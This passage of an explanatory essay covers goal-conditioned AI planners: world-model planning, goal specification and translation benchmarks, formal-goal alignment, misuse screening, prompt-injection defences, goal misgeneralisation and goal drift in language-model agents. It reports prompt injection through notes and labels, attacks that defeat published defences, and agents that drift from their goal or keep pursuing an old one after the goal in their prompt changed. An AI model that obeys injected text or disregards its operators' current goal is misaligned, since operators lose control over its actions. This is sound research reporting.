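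LeCun notes that the scheme is identical to model predictive control, an established engineering method. The new part is learning the model from video and other sensor data. He contrasts this with agents built on language models, which he says go straight from a situation to an action. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as calling that "a very bad way to produce an action" if the system can't predict the consequences. Language models now do well on PDDL tasks, but in those tasks a person has already written out the consequences of each action.

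### The planning loop in V-JEPA 2

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built a working planner along these lines at Meta. They first trained an encoder, a network that turns an image into a grid of numerical features, on more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The recordings carried no rewards and no labels for the task or for success. As with ProWorld, the goal is a photo of the desired result. The program works as follows:

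1. It encodes the current camera image and the goal photo.
2. It samples 800 candidate action sequences from a bell curve.
3. The world model predicts the features that each sequence would lead to.
4. The program scores each sequence by $\|\hat{z} - z_g\|_1$, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted features $\hat{z}$ and the goal's features $z_g$.
5. It moves the bell curve towards the best sequences and samples again, for ten rounds in all.
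6. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting sequence, takes a new image and starts again from step 1.

These settings come from a speed test in which each sequence was only one action long, and choosing an action took 16 seconds. Cosmos, a rival world model that generates video, took 4 minutes per action with a tenth as many samples.

Replanning after every action makes up for a good deal of error. In one test, the best-scoring move was in the right direction but only about half as long as the correct one. A robot that makes this move and then replans will still reach its goal, but replanning can't make up for an error that breaks something.

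### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

Assran and colleagues compared their planner with Octo, a goal-conditioned policy that they had trained further on the same collection of robot recordings. They used hindsight relabelling for this, taking images from up to 20 steps later in a recording as goals. Neither system had seen the two labs where the tests took place. Each lab ran ten trials per task, and the averages were:

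| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The planner clearly did better, but the systems also differ in their earlier training, so planning may not explain the whole difference. The figures are also rough, since V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded at picking up and placing the box far more often than at grasping it in the grasping test, even though picking it up requires grasping it. For picking and placing, the experimenters supplied two intermediate photos and fixed how many steps the robot would spend on each, so people did part of the planning.

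The successor, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), needs less of this help and plans towards a single goal photo. Zholus and colleagues trained world models of up to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recordings with actions, from 12 kinds of robot. On a physical arm, larger models succeeded more often at grasping, lifting and placing. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. Zholus and colleagues also found that a model's prediction error on recorded data falls predictably with training compute and correlates strongly with its planning success. A developer can therefore forecast the average success rate before running a robot, though the average doesn't show which goals will fail.

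Besides size, a planner's predictor and the way it encodes the scene and the goal affect whether it can reach that goal. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports 86.1% success across four families of robot-arm tasks in a benchmark environment, against 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. Replacing only the predictor raised V-JEPA 2.1 to 58.3%, and the remaining gain came with a representation built around objects. The tasks differ from those of 2025, so these results can't be compared directly with the table above.

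### What reward-free exploration guarantees

None of these robots comes with a proof that it can serve every goal. The strongest theorem of that kind concerns much simpler environments. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits the problem into two phases. The agent first explores without a reward function. It then receives one, which an adversary may have chosen, and must find a good policy without collecting more data.

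One algorithm learns, for each state and time step, policies that reach that state at that time as often as possible. It then runs a random mixture of all these policies, counts how often each action led to each next state, and turns the counts into estimated probabilities. Any standard planner can use these estimates. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this works because an agent that knows accurately enough how actions change the state can find a reliable policy for any reward.

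For $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, Jin and colleagues prove that the number of exploration episodes is at most

$$c\,(N_1 + N_2), \qquad N_1 = \frac{A\,S^2 H^5}{\epsilon^2}\,\iota, \qquad N_2 = \frac{A\,S^4 H^7}{\epsilon}\,\iota^3$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\iota$ is the logarithm of $SAH/(p\,\epsilon)$. With probability at least $1-p$, the agent can then come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible expected reward for any number of reward functions. They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can manage with fewer than about $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. If the agent knows the reward in advance, about $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ are enough. Preparing for every goal can therefore cost $S$ times as much as preparing for one.

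The delivery robot's ten squares, each with the vase whole or broken, make 20 states. With 4 actions, 10 steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first term comes to 16 billion episodes and the second to 64 trillion, before constants and logarithms. Learning the real building would take far fewer episodes, because its moves always have the same result and trying each one once would be enough. The bound is larger because it has to cover the worst environment of that size, where outcomes are random.

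The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent can tell which one it is in, and that the environment's probabilities stay the same after exploration. It also assumes that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, which matters for rare disasters. The algorithm may neglect states that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, about 1 in 40,000 in this example, since they can hardly affect the expected reward. But suppose that falling down the stairs is a million times worse than delivering a parcel late. On a scale from 0 to 1, the late parcel can then count for only a millionth, so $\epsilon$ has to be less than a millionth before the guarantee covers the parcel at all. Lowering $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to a ten-millionth multiplies the first term by a trillion.

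Camera images would make $S$ astronomically large, so a useful theorem for robots has to replace the list of states with something more compact. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2020) shows that a known set of features can replace it when both the transitions and the rewards are linear in those features. The number of samples then depends on the number of features and the episode length rather than on $S$. If only the best achievable values are linear in the features, some environments require exponentially many samples. The features therefore have to capture how the world changes, and nobody has proved that V-JEPA's features do.

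### Where "any goal" ends

A planner can be given goals that its training data don't cover. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) tries to fill such gaps by sending the agent where its estimates are most uncertain. The agent can't explore this way when the data are fixed, and *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that forward-backward training can then produce errors for actions the data don't contain. Trained robot policies have the same weakness. In *VLA-JEPA* (2026), two existing policies never tried again after a failed grasp, because their training data contained no second attempts. A policy that had also learned from videos of people did try again. The training data may also not cover the robot's camera position, and Assran and colleagues tried several positions by hand before settling on one that worked.

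Other goals don't fit the input at all. A photo can show the parcel at B, but it can't express "by noon" or "without using the gap", and it includes details the user may not care about, such as where the chairs stand. A reward function can express more, but it still has limits. An operator might want a patrol robot to divide its time evenly between corridors. The value of visiting one corridor then depends on the whole pattern of visits, so no corridor has a fixed value. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that the standard method can miss the best policy for such objectives, and offers a variant that handles them.

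Distant goals are hard to plan for even when the system can represent them. Each prediction builds on the previous one, so errors accumulate, and a search may favour a plan because the model's errors make it look good. The number of candidate plans also grows exponentially with their length, as it does for symbolic planners. LeCun proposes planning at several levels. In his example of a trip from New York to Paris, the top-level plan is to go to the airport and catch a plane, and each predicted state becomes a subgoal for the level below. In the V-JEPA 2 experiments, people still supplied the subgoals for picking and placing.

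A short horizon also limits the guardrails, because they can only penalise harm that the planner looks far enough ahead to predict. A delivery robot that plans one move at a time predicts no harm in going from the loading bay to the door. At the door it predicts that continuing would break the vase, so it turns back, having wasted two moves. If the door had locked behind it, the robot would have no safe way left to reach B.

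## Stating the goal and deciding who may set it

Every planner described so far starts with a goal that someone has already put into a form it accepts. People often make mistakes when they translate a goal into that form, and sometimes the person entering the goal has no authority to set it.

### Five forms of goal

The delivery robot's operator could state the same errand in at least five ways:

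| Form | The errand in this form | Hard to express | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target state | The parcel is at B | Routes and deadlines | Leaving out a fact |
| Reward function | 10 for a delivery, −1 per step | "Never" | Choosing the wrong weights |
| Temporal-logic formula | Eventually the parcel is at B, and the robot is never in the gap | Degrees of success | Allowing an unintended way to satisfy it |
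| Example image | A photo of the parcel at B | Anything a camera can't see | Including irrelevant details |
| Plain language | "Take the parcel to B" | Very little | Ambiguity |

A PDDL planner ignores the vase if the operator leaves `vase-whole` out of the goal. If the operator leaves it out of the initial state instead, the planner treats the vase as already broken and can't find a plan that ends with it whole.

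Reward functions can express trade-offs, but small mistakes in the numbers can change the task completely. Suppose the operator gives the robot a reward of 10 for every arrival at B and subtracts 1 for each step. The robot can then step out of B and back in forever, gaining 8 each time. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) argues that people find target states easier to specify than rewards. It cites experiments in which people wrote poor reward functions, and psychological research suggesting that people plan in terms of goals and subgoals.

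Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to ordinary logic, including $\Diamond$ for "eventually" and $\Box$ for "always". The errand becomes

$$\Diamond\,\text{parcel-at-B} \;\wedge\; \Box\,\neg\,\text{robot-in-gap}$$

This works well for rules about the route, but the formula sets no deadline, so if a robot keeps putting off the delivery, an observer can never say at any point that it has failed. A planner could also satisfy a conditional rule such as "Whenever someone rings, the robot eventually comes" by disconnecting the bell, because the rule is true if nobody ever rings.

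A photo can't show whether a box is full or empty. Plain language can describe contents, routes and deadlines, but "take the parcels to B or C" doesn't specify whether the robot may split them up. Most people will still want to use plain language, so much research goes into translating it.

### From a sentence to a formal goal

Suppose the operator types "take the parcel to B, and mind the vase". A language model receives this sentence along with the domain file and a list of objects, and writes a PDDL goal. It could go wrong in three ways:

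| Output | Parses | Solvable | Means what the operator asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(and (parcel-at B) (vase-whole)` | No | No | No |
| `(and (parcel-at B) (parcel-at C))` | Yes | No | No |
| `(parcel-at B)` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `(and (parcel-at B) (vase-whole))` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Software catches the missing bracket in the first row and the impossible goal in the second. Neither the planner nor VAL catches the error in the third row, because VAL compares the plan only with the generated files, not with the operator's sentence.

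Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, measured how often this happens. Their benchmark pairs 145,918 descriptions with correct problem files in three simple domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Many errors came from models adding object types to domains that have none, probably because many published versions of those domains include them. Even after extra training on the task, the best model reached only 34.2%.

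Newer models do much better. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave each model one worked example and up to three attempts, with feedback after each failure. They accepted a file if it parsed, fitted the domain, led to a plan that VAL passed, and passed review by a second language model. They tested about 60 problems at a time from Planetarium and similar sources, and another 60 that involve time or numerical quantities such as fuel.

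| Model | Planetarium: accepted | Planetarium: right meaning | Time and numbers: accepted | Time and numbers: matches reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58% | 42% | 73% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 98% | 97% | 13% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22% |

The last column uses a stricter test than the "right meaning" column. A file matches only if its objects, initial facts, goal and quantity to optimise are all the same as the reference's, apart from names. A file can fail this test and still be a fair reading of the request, so Opus 4.7 may have misunderstood fewer than 78% of the problems. Nobody has measured how many it misunderstood, and we can't work that out from how many files passed the automatic checks.

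In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 mini served as the critic and was little help. When Rosa and colleagues read 24 outputs themselves, they agreed with it on 13, about what chance would produce. It had accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones, though a stronger critic may do better.

Some requests have no correct translation. If the operator wants the parcel delivered "quietly" and the domain file has no fact about noise, the translator should report that it cannot express the request. If it writes `(parcel-at B)` instead, it drops part of the request without warning the operator. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested this with 90 goals in informal English, half of them impossible to express in the domain provided. Six models from 2025 got between 92% and 96% right. Together,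 they wrote a formal goal for an inexpressible request 18 times out of 270. An early prompt produced many more such errors, until the researchers added examples of why a goal might not fit the domain. The researchers work for a planning company whose employees wrote the goals, so an independent test would be useful.

The results for temporal logic are older and worse. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o wrote valid formulas for 67% of requirements but formulas with the right meaning for only 8%. Giving it five worked examples raised these figures to 78% and 15%. The model mostly failed by using names that the system didn't recognise, as if it had written "drop-off-B" where the robot's software uses "loc2". *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) tests the matching of phrases to the system's names separately from the logic, and also found that existing systems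 lacked an accurate way to do it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may have closed much of the gap, as they did on Planetarium.

These benchmarks probably overstate the models' ability, because the requests are tidier than real ones. For example, a program wrote the descriptions of the 460,000 problems in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) by filling in templates from the PDDL files, so they include details that a real operator would leave out, such as a list of every corridor.

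### Checking the meaning

Two goals can look different and mean the same. If there is only one parcel, `(parcel-at B)` and `(and (parcel-at B) (robot-empty))` describe the same outcome, because a parcel that is at B can't also be on the robot. Zuo and colleagues compare two problem files in three steps:

1. They turn each file into a graph, with a node for every object and every fact, and labelled lines from each fact to the objects it mentions.
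2. They add to each goal all the facts that hold in every goal state the planner could reach, such as `robot-empty` in this example.
3. They look for a one-to-one matching of the objects that makes the two graphs identical.

This method provably gives the right answer, and it takes 12 milliseconds on average. It is this fast only because its second step has a special version for each of the three domains. In general, that step is as hard as planning itself.

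The method also needs a correct file to compare with, which an operator with a new request doesn't have. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, identifies this lack of a reference in new domains as an open problem. *PDDLCoder* (2026) avoids comparing files by running the resulting plans in a simulator for each of its 711 problems. This allows for different but equally good encodings, though a bad goal can pass by luck. For example, a goal that left out the vase would pass if the shortest route to B avoided the gap, and the mistake would show up only after someone rearranged the furniture.

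Operators can also check a goal by reading it back in ordinary language. For temporal logic, fixed templates could supply the English. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) uses such templates to write the test sentences for a benchmark, turning $\Box\varphi$ into "always $\varphi$ holds". The English is stiff, but a template can't correct an error in the formula without the operator noticing, as a language model might. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) asks the language model to explain which phrase of the request became which part of the formula, which makes a dropped phrase easier to spot. Neither method helps with something the operator never mentioned, since someone who forgot the vase while writing the request may well forget it again while checking the translation.

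### Recovering a goal from a mistaken plan

Mechergui and Sreedharan try to find these unmentioned parts of the goal. They argue that people misstate goals largely because they are wrong about what the robot can do and how it will do the task. In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot's shortest plan uses poor tea leaves from the bottom of the cupboard, but the user wanted the good ones and didn't think to say so. The user also suggests that the robot fetch a ladder, climb it and take the good leaves from the top shelf. The robot can't climb ladders, but the suggested plan is still evidence that the user wants the good leaves.

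The method simulates the user's plan in the user's own picture of the robot, where climbing works. Call the resulting set of facts $S$. If $G_H$ is the goal that the user stated and $G^*$ the goal that the user really has, then

$$G_H \subseteq G^* \subseteq S$$

The true goal includes everything the user asked for and nothing that the user's plan would fail to produce. The robot then proceeds as follows:

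1. If it can't reach even $G_H$, it reports that no plan exists.
2. If it can reach a state containing all of $S$, it does so. This must satisfy $G^*$, so it doesn't need to ask anything.
3. Otherwise it asks about one fact at a time, such as "would you mind if the tea was not made with water?", starting with the questions most likely to settle whether the goal is achievable.
4. It stops when it has a plan that covers every fact the user has confirmed and every fact it hasn't asked about, or when the confirmed facts turn out to be impossible together.

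To choose its questions, the robot estimates how likely each fact $f$ is to be part of the goal:

$$p(f \in G^*) \propto e^{-\beta\,|C(\pi_H) - C(\pi_f)|}$$

Here $C(\pi_H)$ is the length of the user's plan, $C(\pi_f)$ is the length of the shortest plan for $G_H$ plus $f$ in the user's picture, and $\beta$ measures how rational the user is. Suppose the ladder plan takes 7 steps and making ordinary tea takes 3. The shortest plan for tea with good leaves also takes 7 steps, so with $\beta = 1$ the fact that the leaves are good gets a weight of $e^0 = 1$. A fact that requires no detour gets $e^{-4}$, or about 0.02. Using the ladder also explains the detour, so the robot has to ask about it. In ten runs of the tea example, the robot asked 4.2 questions on average.

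The delivery robot would not need to ask any questions. Suppose the operator suggests the direct route, believing the gap is wide enough. The operator expects the trip to end with the parcel at B and the vase intact. The robot can achieve both by going the long way round, so it does, even though the operator never mentioned the vase.

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that the method always finds a suitable plan if there is one. It needed no questions in 13 of 25 standard planning problems. It saved few questions in Blocksworld, where it asked 6.4 on average in one problem that had only seven facts to ask about. The tests used simulated users. The researchers deleted one fact from each goal at random, damaged the model of the robot to imitate a user's false beliefs, and had a program answer the questions correctly.

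The method also assumes that the robot already knows the user's false beliefs, which would be hard to arrange outside an experiment. It needs a shared vocabulary too. If neither the user's picture nor the robot's model has a fact for the vase, $S$ doesn't contain one either.

### A goal written wholly in mathematics

A shared vocabulary could stop being shared if the system keeps learning. Tamsin Leake, who works on AI alignment at the research organisation Orthogonal, argues that an AI's concepts will break and re-form as it learns, so a goal that refers to them may come to mean something else. Leake therefore proposes *formal-goal alignment*, in which the goal is made entirely of mathematics. The AI would take that goal as input and choose actions to pursue it. Leake wants the goal to be "eventually aligned", meaning that it leads to good results for every system above some level of ability.

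The main candidate is QACI, the question-answer counterfactual interval. It avoids defining human values by defining a person answering a question. Leake and Persson set it out as follows:

1. Before anyone runs the AI, a person receives a file containing a question and later stores an answer, marked with a digital signature.
2. The formal goal considers all the universes that a computer program could generate, and gives simpler ones more weight. It picks out the universes that contain the question file and two large collections of data, which might include the AI's code and a copy of Wikipedia.
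3. It defines what would have happened if the file had held different bits, such as a request for a good way to score actions. The answer is whatever signed file the person would then have produced.
4. It reads that answer as mathematics. The answer may ask further questions in the same way, so the person can in effect think for a very long time.

Each hypothesis $h$ about where the files are gives a function $s_h$ that scores the AI's possible actions. In the simplest version, the overall score of an action $a$ is the weighted average

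$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_h w_h\, s_h(a)$$

*The formal goal is a pointer*, a 2024 post, responds to the common objection that nobody could compute this by arguing that the AI doesn't have to. A capable system could work out what the calculation would lead to without running it, just as one can know that a shuffled deck has 52 cards without counting them. This answers the objection in principle, but the AI would then be acting on an estimate of its goal. One open problem Leake lists is that a system might destroy something valuable before it is capable enough to realise that the goal forbids it.

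Choosing the person is also difficult. A commenter under the post asks what would happen if that person had Mao Zedong's values. The post's author is 60% confident that nearly everyone would reach the same values after enough clear thinking, but concedes that the problem is huge if that is wrong. The commenter would prefer to point the AI at a social process that most people have reason to trust.

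QACI also needs a mathematical description that picks out one file on one computer in our universe. A file is probably easier to define than human welfare, and Orthogonal's researchers consider even "diamond" harder to define than a file. But Leake and Persson leave important parts as requirements to be met later. For instance, the function that generates the signature must be feasible for people to compute but infeasible for the AI, however clever it becomes.

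Wentworth would instead find a suitable concept inside a trained AI and make it the target of the AI's search. Nobody then has to define the concept, and the AI can use everything it has learned about it. Leake objects that the concept may not survive further learning. It may also be subtly wrong from the start, for example by representing what people approve of instead of what is good for them. But researchers can try Wentworth's approach on existing networks, whereas no experiment has yet shown that QACI finds the right file.

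Leake also expects a maximiser of formal goals to be easier to assure than an ordinary trained AI, because the goal is formal and fully general. This view has some support, since engineers could test one design on thousands of goals with known answers, and A* already keeps its goal test separate from the rest of the planner. But A* can evaluate its goal exactly, while a system given QACI would have to rely on learned guesses about its goal. Leake offers the claim as an impression, not a proof, and recognises that part of the system might take over and pursue something else. Leake also warns that publishing progress on such a maximiser could be dangerous, because the maximiser would work just as well for anyone else's goal.

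### Who may set the goal

Any goal-agnostic planner can be used for harmful goals. Porby thinks goal-agnostic systems would remove much of the danger from AI, but in 2023 put the chance of catastrophe at about 30% and attributed 75–80% of that risk to misuse. Porby also agreed with a commenter that such systems need filtered access, because anyone who can modify a powerful planner can remove its safeguards.

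Where the developer controls access, a program can screen each goal before it reaches the planner. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes such filters for Anthropic's chatbots. In an automated test, the filters cut the share of attempts that obtained forbidden answers from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 24%. Four participants still got past the filters at every level of a later public contest.

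Screening is harder for a robot because a harmless sentence can describe a dangerous act. "Put the bottle next to the heater" is fine if the bottle holds water but not if it holds solvent, so the screen must use the world model's prediction as well as the goal. Language-model planners can't yet be relied on to detect such hazards by themselves. In *SafeAgentBench* (Yin and colleagues, 2025), the most cautious agent refused only 10% of the hazardous household tasks described in detail. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats hazardous instructions as a safety problem, along with misunderstood goals and missing constraints, but leaves deliberate attacks to security research. A robot that passes the safety tests in that survey may therefore still be easy to misuse.

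A user may also split a harmful goal into smaller goals that each look harmless. Screening each goal separately would miss this, so the screen has to record earlier goals and consider them together.

Language-model planners have a further weakness, because they receive instructions and data as the same kind of text. If the delivery robot reads a note on a door, the model may treat it as an order. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank the developer's instructions first, the user's second, and text from web pages or tools last. Under this ranking, the building manager's rule against entering the laboratory would override a visitor's request, and the note on the door would count only as information.

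Training of this kind makes a model follow the ranking most of the time, but can't guarantee that it always will. OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports that further training raised a small model's average score on 16 tests of the ranking from 84% to 94%. That may be enough when instructions conflict by accident, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, at least one of a dozen attempts would succeed about half the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

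A safer design keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, called CaMeL. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a complete program for carrying it out. Another reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs, but can't take actions. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every action against a written policy. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with these protections in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

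This separation protects the program, but untrusted text can still affect the values. Suppose the operator says "take the parcel to the room on its label". A forged label can't make the robot unlock a door, because the program doesn't contain that action, but it can send the parcel to the wrong room unless a policy limits where parcels may go. The design also rules out requests such as "do whatever the note says", where the user wants the text to decide the plan. And it protects only the input goal, so an agent may still go beyond what its user authorised while pursuing that goal.

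## Whether the system pursues the goal it was given

Even when an authorized operator enters the right goal, the system may work towards something else. How easily that happens depends on how the program uses its goal input.

### Two ways to use a goal input

In A*, the goal is a variable that the search reads, so when the operator changes it from B to C, the search looks for C, whatever the robot did on earlier trips. If the code has no bugs, the system pursues the goal the operator entered, at least within the model.

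A goal-conditioned policy gets the goal as a list of numbers next to the camera image, and training determines what effect those numbers have. They may have none. Suppose that during training the robot always took red parcels to B and blue ones to C. A policy $\pi$ that reads the goal $g$ would then behave exactly like one that looks at the parcel. If $c(s)$ is the destination that the parcel's colour suggests in state $s$, then

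$$\pi(s, g) = \pi(s, c(s)) \quad \text{in every training run}$$

Both policies earn the same reward in training, so the reward can't favour the one that reads the goal. When an operator later sends a red parcel to C, the policy that reads the goal goes to C and the other goes to B. Developers can remove this ambiguity by choosing the training destinations at random, but they have to notice it first, and a real building contains many other sources of ambiguity, such as the blue door at B.

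### Coins, keys and chests

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a trained system stays capable in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers meant it to learn. The best-known demonstrations used small networks and arcade games, with one objective built into each agent through its reward. They are old, but they still show the mechanism more clearly than any later work.

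In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training.

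A success rate can make a system appear to pursue the goal it was given when it doesn't. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent picked up coins that happened to lie in its way, and its small advantage over the baseline may only reflect its skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

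More varied training helped a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Variety helped less in a maze experiment, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then spread the cheese over a larger and larger area around it. The agent kept using the corner as its guide until the area was quite large, even though the corner was no longer a reliable guide to the cheese.

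In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. That wasn't a mistake by the standard of its training, because "reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line" fit the rewards equally well. Which goal is right depends only on what the designers intended, and the reward didn't specify that.

Langosco and colleagues also needed a way to separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence. For a recorded run $\tau$, let $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ be its average probability under agents that pursue various goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ its average probability under simple rules that map observations to actions without any goal. By their definition, a policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average,

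$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

An agent that runs expertly past the coin meets the definition, while one that gets stuck in the first pit has merely failed. The researchers could calculate these probabilities only in a very small grid world, so finding out which goal a larger system pursues requires other methods.

The keys-and-chests experiment shows how an agent can come to value a means for its own sake. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to pick up the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen.

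*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of this game to sort levels by whether they expose the mistake. With 3 keys and 10 chests, every key opens a chest, so an agent that seeks keys does almost as well as one that seeks chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, seven keys have no chest to open, and the detours to fetch them delay the reward. Developers can add more levels with surplus keys if they know to expect this confusion. For a planner meant to accept any goal, they would have to anticipate the confusions for goals that nobody has entered yet.

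### Goals given as text

A language-model agent usually receives its goal in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of its input. The model computes each output from the whole input, which also includes later messages, tool results and the record of its own actions. No separate variable holds the goal, so its influence depends on habits from training, such as following instructions, being helpful to whoever is writing, and continuing a pattern. These habits usually favor the same actions, but over a long run they can conflict and lead the agent away from its goal, which researchers call *goal drift*.

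Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. The agent then received news and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The drift score is the share of its money the agent invested in line with its goal without this pressure, minus the share with it. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2.

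All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. With profit as the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. With emissions as the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. A prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only" reduced drift significantly in every case. The messages worked best when they appealed to the models' training. For example, an email explaining how the agent could help pension funds by seeking profit had more effect than a blunt demand.

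The agents found it harder to switch goals than to keep pursuing one. In a second test, the agent had to pursue profits for a while to build up the fund, then return to its real goal of cutting emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the first phase had filled over 90,000 tokens (word fragments). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters. The agents failed more by keeping old stocks than by buying wrong ones, so an operator who watched only their new purchases would have missed much of the drift.

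The agents seem to drift because they copy the pattern of what came before, not just because more text separates the goal from the current decision. To test the effect of distance, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, and the agents drifted much less. When the researchers instead replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. Most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant, though, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

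#### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and scored the whole portfolio at each step $t$:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{\text{money in line with the goal} - \text{money against it}}{\text{total budget}}$$

An agent with three quarters of its money in the right stocks and one quarter in the wrong ones scores 0.25 for drift. Apart from small fluctuations, every newer model scored zero for 30 steps under pressure. Only GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, drifted.

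The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. The system prompt still stated the original goal, but several models continued to behave as GPT-4o-mini had. In a separate test, the researchers let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions and left the rest of the text unchanged. This is close to a direct test of whether the agent responds to its goal input.

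| Model | After taking over the drifted run | After the goal in the prompt changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the goal | Switched |
| GPT-5-mini | Returned to the goal | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifted further | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Identified the goal, pursued it poorly | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Adopted some drift | Kept the old goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Identified the goal, pursued it poorly | Switched |
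| Qwen3-235B | Drifted further | Kept the old goal |

The "thinking" versions reason at length before they act. Menon and colleagues can't tell whether the two models that kept the old goal missed the change or noticed it and followed their earlier behaviour anyway. Either way, the models pursued profit after the goal had been changed to emissions. This differs from a system that works against its operators when they try to change its goal.

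Prioritizing the system prompt over user messages doesn't seem to be enough to prevent drift. When the two conflicted, both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, but drifted easily in the other tests. The Gemini models nearly always followed the user. Some apparent drift came from an unclear prompt. GPT-5-mini returned fully to its goal only when the prompt stated that the whole budget counted, including stocks it already held.

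These results come from ten runs per setting with models from 2025, so current models may do better. The effect also varied with the environment. In a second simulation, Menon and colleagues told agents to rank emergency patients by insurance, while messages and the deaths of critical patients put pressure on them to rank by severity. An agent that switches to ranking by severity gets a bad drift score, even though it is treating the sickest patients first. Drift scores measure only how closely an agent keeps to the goal it was given, so a good score is desirable only when the goal is good.

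### Two cases from 2026

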